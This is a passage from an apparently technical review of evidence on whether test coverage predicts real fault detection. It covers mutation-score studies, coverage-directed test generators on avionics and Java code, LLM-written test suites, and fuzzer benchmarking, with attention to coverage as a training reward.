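In the same pairs of suites, coverage was a poor guide to which suite caught the real fault. The test that exposed the fault increased statement coverage in 222 of the 480 pairs. In the other 258, the suite that caught the fault covered no more statements than the suite that missed it, so a reward for coverage would not have favored it. The mutation score rose in 153 of those 258 pairs. These programs already had thorough suites, so coverage had little room to rise. In less well-tested code, the tests that expose faults would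 probably add coverage more often.

Just and colleagues also ran 35,141 suites from three automatic test generators. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real fault, and this correlation was significantly stronger than the one for statement coverage in four of the five programs. To control for coverage, they compared suites that caught a fault with suites that missed it, counting only mutants that both suites had reached. The suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of 194 faults.

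Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this work had ignored the number of tests in each suite. They used 231 of the same Java faults and 68 from C programs. For each fault, they pooled developers' tests with generated tests, then drew 10,000 random suites of varying sizes and another 10,000 at each of 20 fixed sizes. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75 when sizes were mixed, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when size was fixed. The researchers concluded that the strong correlations in earlier work were mostly an effect of suite size.

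Other results from Papadakis and colleagues suggest that mutation scores do help predict fault detection. Among suites of the same size, they compared the top-scoring 10% with randomly chosen suites. The top-scoring suites were significantly more likely to detect 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For those faults, the chance of detection was higher by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. Papadakis and colleagues suggest that a few mutants imitate each real fault well and the rest add noise to the score. Only about 1% of the mutants behaved much like the fault in question.

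### What fixing the size does to a correlation

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) later re-examined all four of these studies in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*. The team included Gopinath, Holmes and Just, who had published conflicting results. They argue that using random suites of a fixed size is a misleading way to judge coverage or mutation scores.

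Researchers who hold suite size constant usually regard it as a confounder, a common cause of both coverage and fault finding. A bigger suite covers more code and also finds more faults, so the two would be correlated even if covering code did nothing to find faults. If size is a confounder, holding it constant is the right thing to do.

But the same correlations also fit a different explanation. A developer may set out to cover more of the program, write more tests to do so, and find more faults as a result. Size is then a mediator, a step between the aim and the outcome, and holding it constant removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. Correlations alone can't show which explanation is true. The number of tests also isn't a natural quantity to hold constant, because developers don't set out to write a certain number of tests, and they can merge or split tests without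 changing what the suite checks.

Fixing suite size also leaves less variation to study. Two random selections of 3,000 tests from Joda Time's 3,857 share 78% of their tests on average, so their coverage can hardly differ. But suites of 3 or 10 tests overlap very little, so overlap can't explain low correlations at those sizes.

Chen and colleagues identify a further problem that affects studies of single real faults. A suite either detects the fault or doesn't, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a continuous score can't reach 1. If the score follows a normal distribution and a suite detects the fault with probability p, the highest possible correlation is

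r_max = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The correlation reaches this ceiling when every suite above some score detects the fault and every suite below it fails to. The ceiling is about 0.80 when p is 0.5, 0.58 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and only 0.27 when p is 0.99. By the usual rules of thumb, a correlation of 0.27 is weak, yet here it would describe a perfect relationship.

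One of the faults in the Java collection, Closure-100, shows how much this matters. Its pool has 6,068 tests, of which 23 detect the fault. A random suite with 10% of the pool leaves out any given test about nine times in ten, so the chance that it leaves out all 23 is about 0.9²³, or 9%. The other 91% of suites detect the fault. The table applies the same calculation to four suite sizes and sets the ceiling beside the correlation that the researchers observed between mutation score and detection:

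| Suite size, as a share of the pool | Chance of detecting the fault | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 15% | 98% | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The observed correlation falls by almost three quarters from the first row to the last, but it is between 55% and 59% of the ceiling in every row. Nearly all of the fall therefore comes from the ceiling. (The researchers advise against using the ratio as a formal correction, because the exact ceiling depends on how the scores are distributed.)

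Suite size still seems to play some part for this fault. When the researchers mixed suites of all sizes up to 20% of the pool, the correlation was 0.70, close to the maximum the formula allows. Fixing the size therefore weakened the correlation even relative to the maximum possible, though by much less than the drop in the raw correlation.

For another fault, Lang-51, the correlation rose instead when suite size was fixed, from 0.39 with sizes mixed to between 0.57 and 0.70. Only one test in the pool detects this fault. If size were simply a confounder, fixing it should have lowered the correlation for every fault. For Chart-24, 42% of the tests in the pool detect the fault, so practically every suite does too. This leaves almost no difference between suites for a mutation score to predict, and the correlation is zero at every fixed size.

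These calculations undermine the conclusion that Papadakis and colleagues drew from their weak correlations. They weaken Inozemtseva and Holmes's findings much less. Inozemtseva and Holmes correlated coverage with the share of mutants killed, which is a proportion rather than a yes-or-no outcome, so the ceiling doesn't apply. The arguments about causes and reduced variation do apply, but they don't explain away the near-zero result for Joda Time.

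### Choosing tests by coverage

Chen and colleagues propose a more realistic experiment, in which coverage or mutants determine which tests go into the suite. They used the same 231 Java faults, with all the developers' tests for each. They picked tests at random and added a test to the suite only if it covered something new, stopping when no test could add coverage. They repeated this 100 times for each fault, did the same with killed mutants in place of coverage, and at each step compared the suites with random ones of equal size.

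At equal size, test sets chosen by either method beat those chosen at random. Coverage did at least as well as mutants until nothing was left to cover. Killing all the mutants takes many more tests, so the researchers extended the comparison by either adding tests from a fresh round of coverage-based selection or switching to killing mutants. Coverage followed by mutants had the highest chance of detecting the fault at every step. Coverage was a good guide while large parts of the program had no tests, and mutants were a better one after that.

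Probabilistic coupling, as the researchers call it, is the probability that a test detects a fault given that it meets a particular goal, such as running a certain line or killing a certain mutant. It helps explain why coverage stops being useful for selecting tests. If two tests run the faulty line and only one detects the fault, the coupling is 0.5. If the test that misses the fault is selected first, the line counts as covered, and the other test adds no coverage unless it covers something else. Killing the right mutant is usually harder than running the line, and a test that does so is more likely to detect the fault.

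The effect is clear when coverage is used to choose which tests to drop. The researchers began with suites that detected the fault and reduced them to smaller ones. Most of the suites that still killed the same mutants also detected the fault, but those that kept only their coverage lost a substantial part of their ability to detect it. A reward for coverage with a penalty for length would likewise push a model towards the fewest tests that still run all the code.

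This experiment is the best evidence that coverage can guide the choice of tests, but it leaves out the choice of assertions, which a model writing its own tests also has to make. Developers had already written every test in the pool, including its assertions, and at least one test exposed the fault. Coverage could affect which tests went into the suite but not what they checked. In the reach-and-check model, this amounts to holding y fixed, where more coverage never hurts.

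Two findings from the 2014 dispute still hold. A project with low coverage very probably has a weak suite, as Gopinath and colleagues found. But if two suites for the same program have the same number of tests, the one with higher coverage may be no better, as Inozemtseva and Holmes found. Coverage may still be useful as a guide, because correlations among random suites don't measure what happens when someone uses coverage to choose the next test.

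The designer of a reward has more reason to compare suites of equal size when the length of the model's output or the time to run the tests is limited. How much each test detects then matters, so the results for random suites of equal size, which are less favourable to coverage, are more relevant. If the model can write as many tests as it likes, any faults it finds because the reward led it to write more tests are a real gain.

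### Suites written by language models

All these results come from tests that people wrote or that older tools generated. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the studies by Inozemtseva and Holmes and by Papadakis and colleagues with 11 language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They ran two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 versions. Each version wrote two test suites for each of 318 Java methods that had once contained a real fault, one from the faulty code and one from the corrected code. This produced 8,268 suites with just over 100,000 tests in total.

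The researchers drew random collections of 100 methods with their suites, computed the average coverage and mutation score of each collection, and correlated the two over 1,000 draws. For tests written from the corrected code, the answer depended on what they compared:

| Comparison | Coverage and mutation score | Coverage and real faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Suites from all models pooled | 0.27 to 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.39 |
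| Suites from a single model | mostly below 0.2 | typically below 0.2 |

When the researchers instead compared the models' overall averages, coverage was far more informative. Models with higher branch coverage also had higher mutation scores, with a correlation of 0.82. Suite size explained little of this correlation. The number of tests was almost unrelated to the mutation score in the pooled suites, and the correlation across models was still 0.78 when the researchers kept exactly ten tests from each suite. This differs sharply from the older results, in which size accounted for much of the apparent value of coverage. One possible reason is that the language models usually wrote around ten tests per suite, whereas the random suites of 2014 had from 3 to 3,000.

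The comparison between models is fragile because it uses only 13 data points and depends on averaging over methods. When the researchers instead added up the branches and mutants across all methods, which gives large methods more weight, the correlation for branch coverage fell to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

The low correlations within a single model don't establish that coverage is a poor reward, even though training works on one model at a time. Each model wrote only one suite for each version of a method, so two draws from the same model differ only in which methods they contain. The low correlations therefore mean that a model wasn't much more likely to catch the fault in the methods it covered best. They don't measure what happens when a model writes several suites for the same method and training favours the one with the highest coverage.

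*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found an even weaker link, with a correlation with mutation score of 0.11 for line coverage and 0.10 for branch coverage. Nearly all the suites that ran had coverage close to 100%, while their mutation scores varied. Such a narrow range of coverage tends to weaken any correlation, so the low figures don't prove that coverage is irrelevant in general. But with coverage already so high, rewarding it would probably do little to improve models that write suites like these. Longer suites tended to have lower mutation scores, with a correlation of −0.39 for lines of test code. Adding tests can't make a suite kill fewer mutants, so models probably write more tests for classes that are harder to test.

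In their main comparisons, Zhao and colleagues gave the models code that was already correct. This suits regression testing, where tests are meant to catch mistakes introduced later, but developers often want to know whether the code has a fault now. When the models wrote their tests from the faulty version, coverage no longer reliably indicated whether a suite would expose the fault. Mutation scores couldn't replace coverage, because tests that expose the fault fail on the faulty code before any mutation, so mutation analysis would have to discard them.

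## Do tests generated to reach coverage find faults?

Long before language models wrote tests, engineers had tools that generated tests solely to reach coverage. These tools search for any inputs that raise coverage, so experiments with them are the closest earlier evidence on what happens when coverage becomes the target.

*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) gives the most detailed comparison, using seven control systems. Four came from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins: two parts of a cockpit display manager (DWM_1 and DWM_2) and the vertical and lateral logic of a flight guidance system (Vertmax and Latctl). Docking, a NASA example, describes a space shuttle approaching the International Space Station. Infusion Manager and Alarms are parts of a pump that delivers drugs to patients. Each system runs as a loop that reads inputs, computes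 and produces outputs, so a test is a sequence of steps.

The researchers made 250 mutants of each system and generated tests for four coverage criteria: decision coverage, condition coverage (each condition must be both true and false), MC/DC, and the newer Observable MC/DC. The tests came from a model checker, a program that searches through the states a system can reach. For each coverage goal, the researchers gave the model checker the claim that no input could meet it. If the claim was false, the model checker returned a counterexample, which became a test. This method guarantees the highest coverage the system allows.

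One test per goal produces a lot of overlap, so the researchers kept only tests that added coverage. They paired each reduced suite with a random suite that had the same total number of steps, drawn from 1,000 random tests of 2 to 10 steps. Neither kind of suite needed assertions, because an oracle compared every output with its correct value. The table gives the median percentage of mutants killed, with the generated suite first and the random suite second:

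| System | Decision | Condition | MC/DC | Observable MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latctl | 34 / 58 | 49 / 84 | 80 / 93 | 95 / 90 |
| Vertmax | 31 / 41 | 46 / 76 | 59 / 78 | 98 / 77 |
| DWM_1 | 13 / 32 | 18 / 25 | 19 / 36 | 91 / 84 |
| DWM_2 | 48 / 71 | 76 / 78 | 80 / 86 | 96 / 89 |
| Docking | 20 / 2 | 22 / 2 | 23 / 2 | 27 / 2 |
| Infusion Manager | 26 / 9 | 27 / 10 | 32 / 11 | 43 / 12 |
| Alarms | 36 / 15 | 41 / 15 | 41 / 15 | 58 / 15 |

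On all four avionics systems, suites generated for the three older criteria killed fewer mutants than random suites. The worst case was decision coverage on DWM_1, where the generated suites reached 100% coverage but killed 59% fewer mutants. (The paper's introduction puts the largest deficit at 40.6%, but its detailed results include this larger one.)

The generated suites did far better than random ones on the other three systems. Much of what these systems do happens only after a specific sequence of inputs, which random tests rarely produce. Even the full pool of 1,000 random tests covered only 58% to 69% of the decision outcomes, compared with 92% to 98% for the generated suites. The avionics systems can move from almost any state to any other, so random tests covered them almost completely, and generating tests for coverage could add little.

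### The shortest route to coverage

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers showed that a tool can reach coverage without testing much. In *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?*, Heimdahl, George and Weber (2004) put 100 faults into a model of a flight guidance system. Random testing found 66 of them. Given the same amount of time, tests generated for decision coverage found 56, and tests generated to put every variable into each of its possible states found 32.

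The generated tests averaged just over one step, because the model checker always returned the shortest counterexample. The aircraft has two guidance units, one active and one spare, and the spare accepts commands that put it directly into any mode. Most of the tests made the unit under test the spare and then commanded it into the required mode. These tests met the coverage goals without running the complicated rules an active unit uses to choose its mode, so they could not find faults in those rules.

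Heimdahl and colleagues then closed the loophole by forcing the unit to stay active, which required detailed knowledge of the system. The suite for state coverage now found 46 faults instead of 32, still far fewer than random testing found.

### Masking

A short test can run faulty code and produce a wrong value that never reaches an output. Testing researchers call this masking when a later part of the computation blocks the wrong value. Whalen, Gay and colleagues (2013), in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, illustrate it with a program of two lines, which in simpler notation are:

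```text
x = a or b
output = x and c
```

Suppose the programmer wrote "and" instead of "or" in the first line. Both suites below satisfy MC/DC, but only one detects the mistake:

| Suite | Inputs that are true | Correct output | Output with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | false | false |
| 1 | b | false | false |
| 1 | c | false | false |
| 1 | a, b and c | true | true |
| 2 | a and c | true | false |
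| 2 | b and c | true | false |
| 2 | c | false | false |
| 2 | a | false | false |

In suite 1, the fault makes x wrong in the first two tests, but c is false in both, so the output is false whatever x is. MC/DC requires a and b to affect x, but it does not require x to affect anything at the same time.

A model checker that generates tests to reach coverage doesn't select them for their ability to find faults. Gay and colleagues found that its tests changed only a few inputs and left the rest at false or zero, which often masks errors. Many tests also ended before a wrong internal value could reach an output. Random tests vary every input and run longer, so more errors reach an output.

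The researchers measured this effect by repeating the experiment with an oracle that also checked every internal variable. On Latctl, the share of mutants killed rose from 49% to 94% for the condition coverage suites and from 84% to 98% for the matching random suites. Both kinds of suite had triggered nearly all the faults, but many more of them failed to show up in the outputs when the tests were generated for coverage. Across the avionics systems, the largest deficit for generated suites shrank from 59% to 15%. Checking every internal variable is often impractical, because someone has to specify the correct value of each one.

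In the reach-and-check model described earlier, pursuing coverage does no harm if checking takes nothing from the test writer's budget. Here an oracle checked every output, but pursuing coverage lowered detection. The model leaves out propagation, which depends on the test's inputs. A reward for coverage could therefore favour inputs that are less likely to carry a fault's effect to the output, even if a separate system supplied perfect assertions.

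### Adding propagation to the criterion

Whalen and colleagues designed Observable MC/DC to deal with masking. Let P(t) be the program's output on test t, and let P[v/c](t) be its output when condition c is forced to take the value v. For every condition c, the suite must contain

- a test t with P(t) ≠ P[true/c](t), and
- a test t with P(t) ≠ P[false/c](t).

Changing the condition in each direction must change something the oracle checks. Suite 1 fails this requirement. Forcing a to false never changes the output, because in each test either c is false or b keeps x true.

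Applying the definition directly would mean rerunning the tests with each condition altered, much as mutation analysis does. Whalen and colleagues instead attach a tag to each condition's value and follow the tag through the computation. An operation that masks the value drops its tag, and a goal counts as met if the tag reaches an output. This method slightly overcounts, because a condition that chooses between two branches is counted even if both set the output to zero.

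In the 2013 experiment, Observable MC/DC suites killed 95% of the mutants on Latctl, compared with 55% for ordinary MC/DC suites, despite having slightly fewer tests (47 against 51). On DWM_1 the figures were 91% and 3%, but the observable suites had 236 tests and the ordinary ones only 26, so size probably explains part of the gap. The 2015 study controlled for size by comparing each suite with a random one of the same size. Observable MC/DC suites beat the random suites on all seven systems when the oracle checked only outputs.

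Observable MC/DC also depends less than ordinary MC/DC on how programmers structure their code. Whalen and colleagues rewrote DWM_1 to use fewer intermediate variables and more complicated expressions without changing its behaviour. This raised the share of mutants killed by suites generated for ordinary MC/DC from 3% to 82%, while the share for Observable MC/DC fell only from 91% to 88%. Splitting complicated expressions into many simple ones generally makes ordinary MC/DC easier to satisfy and its suites weaker. Gay, Rajan and colleagues warn in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* that developers can "cheat" ordinary MC/DC by restructuring a program.

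Observable MC/DC is harder to satisfy than ordinary MC/DC, and many of its goals are impossible to meet. On Docking, the generated suites met only 51% of its goals, compared with 92% for ordinary MC/DC. A model checker can prove that a goal is impossible, but most other methods cannot distinguish an impossible goal from one they have failed to reach. A suite that meets every achievable goal can still be poor at finding faults. The generated suites killed only 27% of the mutants on Docking and 43% on Infusion Manager.

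### Coverage as a supplement

Gay and colleagues also tried using coverage to choose among tests that already existed. They went through the 1,000 random tests in random order and kept only those that added coverage. The table compares the two uses of decision coverage, again giving the median percentage of mutants killed:

| System | Generated for coverage | Random, same size as generated | Random tests selected for coverage | Random, same size as selected |
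|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latctl | 34 | 58 | 81 | 78 |
| Vertmax | 31 | 41 | 62 | 57 |
| DWM_1 | 13 | 32 | 34 | 33 |
| DWM_2 | 48 | 71 | 80 | 77 |
| Docking | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Infusion Manager | 26 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Alarms | 36 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

On the avionics systems, the generated and selected suites both had 100% decision coverage, but the selected suites killed 1.7 to 2.6 times as many mutants. Size accounts for some of the difference. Random suites matched in size to the selected suites killed more mutants than those matched to the generated suites, which suggests that the selected suites had more steps.

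The abstract of the 2015 paper reports an advantage of up to 13.5% for selected suites over generated ones, but the paper's own results contradict this figure. It is probably a misprint for 135%, which *Moving the Goalposts* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2014) gives for an earlier version of the study.

Selecting tests by coverage showed a much smaller benefit when compared with random suites of equal size. The largest gain was 13.1%, for Observable MC/DC on Vertmax, and most gains on the avionics systems were below 8%. On the other three systems, selection made little difference because the random tests never reached most of the difficult code.

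The two uses of coverage can yield different tests. Selection can only return tests that random generation has already made, which vary all their inputs and often run for several steps. A model checker can return any test that meets the goal, including kinds that random generation would almost never produce. Chen and colleagues' finding that coverage helped to select developer-written tests fits this pattern, as does the aviation rule that engineers should derive tests from requirements and measure coverage afterwards.

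### Real faults in the infusion pump

Two of the seven systems came with real faults, seven in Infusion Manager and three in Alarms. Gay and colleagues generated tests from the faulty versions, as a developer who didn't yet know about the faults would have to. All the faults were in the same program, so the researchers could not tell which one had made a test fail. They therefore measured the percentage of tests that failed. The table gives the medians when the oracle checked only outputs, again with generated suites first and random ones second:

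| Criterion | Infusion Manager | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 6 / 32 | 90 / 94 |
| Condition | 11 / 29 | 91 / 94 |
| MC/DC | 2 / 27 | 94 / 94 |
| Observable MC/DC | 40 / 30 | 40 / 94 |

On Infusion Manager, suites generated to satisfy MC/DC did 93.4% worse than random suites at finding faults, the largest deficit in the study. Yet generated suites had killed almost three times as many mutants of the same system as random ones. Masking seems to be part of the reason, because the generated tests failed more often than the random tests once the oracle also checked internal variables. The faults needed particular combinations of events and took several steps to affect an output, but the generated tests lasted only one or two steps.

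The 93% deficit is in the share of tests that fail, not in the number of faults found. A suite has exposed a fault even if only 2% of its tests fail, and one in which 30% fail may have found the same fault repeatedly. The measure also favours long tests, which have more chances to fail. On Alarms it mostly reflects a single fault, a failure to detect alarms during the first step, which almost every random test triggered. This may explain much of the poor result for Observable MC/DC there.

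The real faults also differed from the mutants because most were omissions, with no code for a test to cover. For example, the software had no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. Good results on mutants may therefore overstate how well generated tests find real faults, but ten faults from one device are too few to show by how much.

The study's other main limitation is that all its generated tests came from model checkers that do just enough to meet each goal. A tool that produced longer and more varied tests might reach the same coverage and detect more faults. The systems were also small reactive models with simple inputs, quite unlike most software that language models write tests for.

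### Search-based test generators

EvoSuite, a widely studied tool for Java, instead starts with random test suites, scores them, and then repeatedly alters and recombines the best ones. Gay describes the score it uses for branch coverage in *To Call, or Not to Call*. Each branch contributes a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means covered, and the search tries to minimize the total. An uncovered branch adds less to the total if a test came close to taking it. In the discount function, an input of 90 is closer to satisfying "amount > 100" than an input of 50, so the search can make progress before it covers the branch.

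*An Industrial Evaluation of Unit Test Generation* (Almasi, Hemmati and colleagues, 2017) compared EvoSuite with Randoop, a largely random generator, on 25 real faults from a life insurance and pensions calculator. Each tool ran ten times per fault. With three minutes per run, EvoSuite detected the fault in 51% of runs and Randoop in 37%. With 15 minutes, the figures were 56% and 38%.

The tool that aimed for coverage did better here, unlike on the avionics systems. A likely reason is that 20 of the 25 faults made the program throw an exception. An unhandled exception fails a test without any assertion, so masking matters much less and the main difficulty is reaching the fault. The comparison also gave the tools equal time instead of limiting them to suites of equal size.

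More searching for coverage improved fault detection in this experiment, and Gay found the same on 353 real faults in five open-source Java projects. The average chance that an EvoSuite suite detected its fault rose from 22% with two minutes of search to 26% with ten. Detection showed no sign of rising and then falling, as it can under over-optimisation, though two time limits are a weak test for that pattern. EvoSuite also adds assertions automatically by recording what the program does, so its suites can gain coverage without losing checks. In both experiments the tools generated tests from the corrected program, so the recorded behaviour was right.

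Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015), in *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, ran EvoSuite, Randoop and a commercial tool, Agitar, on the 357 Java faults that Just and colleagues had collected. Together, the generated suites detected 55.7% of the faults, but only 19.9% of individual suites detected the fault they were run against. The researchers recommended better coverage, because some suites never ran the faulty code, along with better error propagation and more sensitive assertions.

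EvoSuite also reaches coverage through shortcuts. Gay gives an example in which one method calls another only with numbers that are zero or above, and the called method mishandles negative numbers. A generator can cover all the called method's branches through the caller without ever trying a negative number, whereas a person would probably also test the called method on its own.

Gay tried to remove this shortcut by counting a branch in a public method only if a test called that method directly. The stricter rule lowered the number of faults found from 158 to 151 because it made coverage harder to reach in the time available, though the difference in the chance of detection was not statistically significant. Each version found faults that the other missed, since some faults appear only when methods interact. Switching between scoring functions during the search may help. In *Learning how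 to search*, Almulla and Gay let the tool do this, and for two of their three testing goals it detected faults that the other techniques missed.

The avionics and Java studies reach different conclusions about whether generating tests for coverage beats random testing. A plausible explanation is that aiming for coverage helps when faulty code is hard to reach and its failures are easy to see, but can do harm when random tests reach the code anyway and errors are easily masked. This does not account for every fault that the tools miss. In the insurance program, half of the undetected cases depended on specific values, like the input of exactly 100 that exposes the mistake in the discount function, and branch coverage does not direct a generator toward them.

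## Do coverage and bug counts pick the same best fuzzer?

Fuzzers, which feed a program many generated inputs in search of crashes, usually aim for coverage too, but their tests need no assertions. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, the guide to one widely used fuzzer, sets out the search as a loop. The fuzzer

1. loads starting inputs from the user into a queue;
2. takes the next input and trims it as far as it can without changing how the program behaves;
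3. alters the input repeatedly, for instance by flipping bits or joining it to part of another input, and runs the program on each altered copy;
4. adds a copy to the queue if it made the program move through the code in a way that no earlier input had; and
5. goes back to step 2.

Inputs that crash the program go into a separate folder. Coverage therefore determines which inputs the fuzzer builds on, but not which ones have exposed a bug. (Some fuzzers instead learn by reinforcement which inputs to try, with penalties for invalid ones.)

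Some errors don't crash a program, so developers usually add a sanitizer, a tool that inserts checks for problems such as reading memory outside an array. These checks run on every input, so a fuzzer can't gain coverage by leaving them out, as suite A did for the discount function. This means y is fixed in the reach-and-check model. But the checks catch only certain kinds of bug. A fuzzer could run the faulty discount function on an input of 100 and miss the bug, because returning 100 instead of 90 doesn't cause a crash.

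Running faulty code often does not trigger the bug, even when the bug is one that the checks can recognise. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) describe reinserting previously fixed bugs into a collection of real programs. Each bug has a small monitor that records when an input reaches the faulty code and when it also meets the conditions that trigger the fault. In 24-hour runs, three fuzzers together reached 77 of the 127 bugs but triggered only 43.

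Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs coverage-guided fuzzers on more than 1,000 open-source projects, usually at least once a day. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.12 million sessions from 878 of these projects and found that bugs were more likely to be detected when coverage had changed, whether up or down. The link with falling coverage suggests that code changes may explain both the shifts in coverage and the bugs, since OSS-Fuzz keeps testing new versions. An earlier study it cites traced 77% of bugs found by OSS-Fuzz to recent code changes. The result therefore doesn't show that a fuzzer with higher coverage finds more bugs than one with lower coverage.

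### High correlation, moderate agreement

Researchers often compare fuzzers by coverage because bugs are rare, and the fuzzers might not find any in a well-tested program. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested whether the fuzzers that achieve the most coverage also find the most bugs. They used FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, to run ten fuzzers on 24 C programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each fuzzer on each program.

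The programs contained real bugs, which the researchers identified only after the campaigns ended, so the study didn't depend on a list of bugs that earlier fuzzers had found. The campaigns produced 341,595 bug reports. Software sorted these into 409 groups, and two engineers removed the remaining duplicates by hand, leaving 235 distinct bugs. No fuzzer found any bugs in seven of the 24 programs.

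In the other 17 programs, the correlation between branches covered and bugs found averaged 0.91. But the researchers also ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by coverage and by bugs found, and the two rankings agreed only moderately. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.38 after one hour and 0.49 after 23 hours.

An invented example with three fuzzers shows how both results can be true:

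| Fuzzer | Branches and bugs after 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 23 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 and 1 | 5,400 and 2 | 5,800 and 3 |
| B | 4,800 and 2 | 5,200 and 3 | 5,600 and 4 |
| C | 4,600 and 3 | 5,000 and 4 | 5,400 and 5 |

Bugs rise whenever coverage rises along each row, so the correlation is perfect. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage within any column reverses their ranking by bugs. Someone choosing by coverage would pick A, which finds the fewest bugs at every stage.

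Böhme and colleagues calculated their correlation along the rows, from averages at successive points in the campaigns. Neither total coverage nor the total number of bugs found can fall during a campaign, so a high correlation is almost inevitable. A campaign's total electricity use would also correlate strongly with the bugs found. The 0.91 correlation is therefore little help in choosing a fuzzer, and the agreement between rankings is more useful.

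Some of the disagreement could come from fuzzers that perform almost equally well and are ranked by chance. The researchers therefore also looked at pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly in both coverage and bugs. Coverage and bugs still favoured different fuzzers on 10% to 15% of programs. Disagreement fell to 4% under the strictest test of significance, but only 11 of the 45 pairs met that test on enough programs. Someone who relies on coverage doesn't know whether the difference in bugs is significant. When the researchers required significance only for coverage, disagreement was between 18% and 23%.

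Böhme and colleagues suggest that exposing bugs may require different abilities than reaching new code. The fuzzers covered most of their branches within the first 15 minutes, partly because the starting inputs already covered much of each program, and they kept finding bugs long after new branches had become scarce. The researchers still consider coverage an excellent target for guiding a fuzzer's search, because bugs are too rare to serve that purpose. They recommend reporting both coverage and bug counts when evaluating fuzzers.

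### How reliable is a ranking by bugs?

A ranking by bugs found may itself be a poor guide to which fuzzers are best at finding bugs. Böhme and colleagues checked the coverage rankings for noise by comparing two random sets of 20 campaigns, and found very strong agreement, but they didn't report the same check for bugs. They also compared rankings by number of bugs found with rankings by time to the first bug, and these agreed at only 0.67, which makes the 0.49 for coverage look less poor.

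The number of bugs a fuzzer finds can vary widely between campaigns. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*, ran the same fuzzer on the PDF library poppler 20 times, for 23 hours each, and each run found between 1 and 13 distinct bug signatures. Averaging over many campaigns reduces this variation, but it can't make up for a shortage of bugs in the program. If a program has only one bug, the ranking shows only which fuzzers are good at finding that bug, however many campaigns the researchers run.

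*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such rankings can be trusted. The team, which included Böhme, reused the FuzzBench data, with nine fuzzers and 16 targets (programs, or separate entry points into one). Three targets had a single known bug, while one had 49. The researchers also ran eight fuzzers on 18 targets from Magma, a collection of reinserted bugs by Hazimeh and colleagues.

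Their method, split-half reliability, comes from psychology. If all the questions in a test measure the same ability, people who do well on one half of the questions should also do well on the other half. Madadi and colleagues applied this to fuzzers as follows:

1. Divide the targets at random into two halves.
2. Rank the fuzzers on each target, then combine these ranks into one overall ranking for each half.
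3. Calculate the correlation between the two overall rankings.
4. Repeat for up to 10,000 different divisions and take the average.

They then ranked the fuzzers by coverage on one half and by bugs on the other, to see how well coverage predicts a separate bug count. The table gives the average agreement:

| Measures used on the two halves | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
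| Bugs and bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage and bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, ranking fuzzers by coverage on some programs predicted their bug ranking on other programs much better than ranking them by bugs did. On Magma, the two methods did about equally well. Madadi and colleagues think bug rankings were more consistent on Magma because its designers put many known bugs into each program, while FuzzBench relies on bugs that were already there.

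A standard formula from psychology explains how a proxy can predict an outcome better than an earlier measurement of the outcome itself. Suppose each ranking reflects a stable ability plus noise, and the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other. Let r_c and r_b be the reliabilities of coverage and bug counts, and let ρ be the correlation that the two would have without noise. The correlation between coverage on one half and bugs on the other is then

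ρ × √(r_c × r_b).

This is higher than r_b, the reliability of bug counts, whenever ρ exceeds √(r_b / r_c). On FuzzBench, that threshold is about two thirds, so coverage could be a clearly imperfect proxy and still predict better than a noisy bug count. On Magma, where bug counts are more reliable, the threshold is 0.88.

Solving the formula for ρ gives 0.89 on Magma and 1.13 on FuzzBench. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the assumptions don't hold exactly, and eight or nine fuzzers are too few for a precise estimate. But both figures suggest that, when results are averaged over many programs, the fuzzers that cover the most code also tend to find the most bugs.

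The result is less reassuring for a single program. With one target in each half, agreement between bug rankings was 0.07, and coverage predicted bugs at only 0.16. Low reliability can reflect real differences between targets as well as chance, because the two halves contain different targets. Madadi and colleagues found that a fuzzer could excel on one FuzzBench target and do badly on others. Someone testing one program needs to know about a fuzzer's unusual strength on that program, which averaging would hide.

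Chance variation between campaigns also doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement Böhme and colleagues found within programs. They ran up to 60 campaigns for each fuzzer on each of ten programs, and going beyond 20 hardly improved the agreement between coverage and bugs. The later study therefore makes coverage look better for choosing a fuzzer for general use, but doesn't show that coverage picks the best one for each program.

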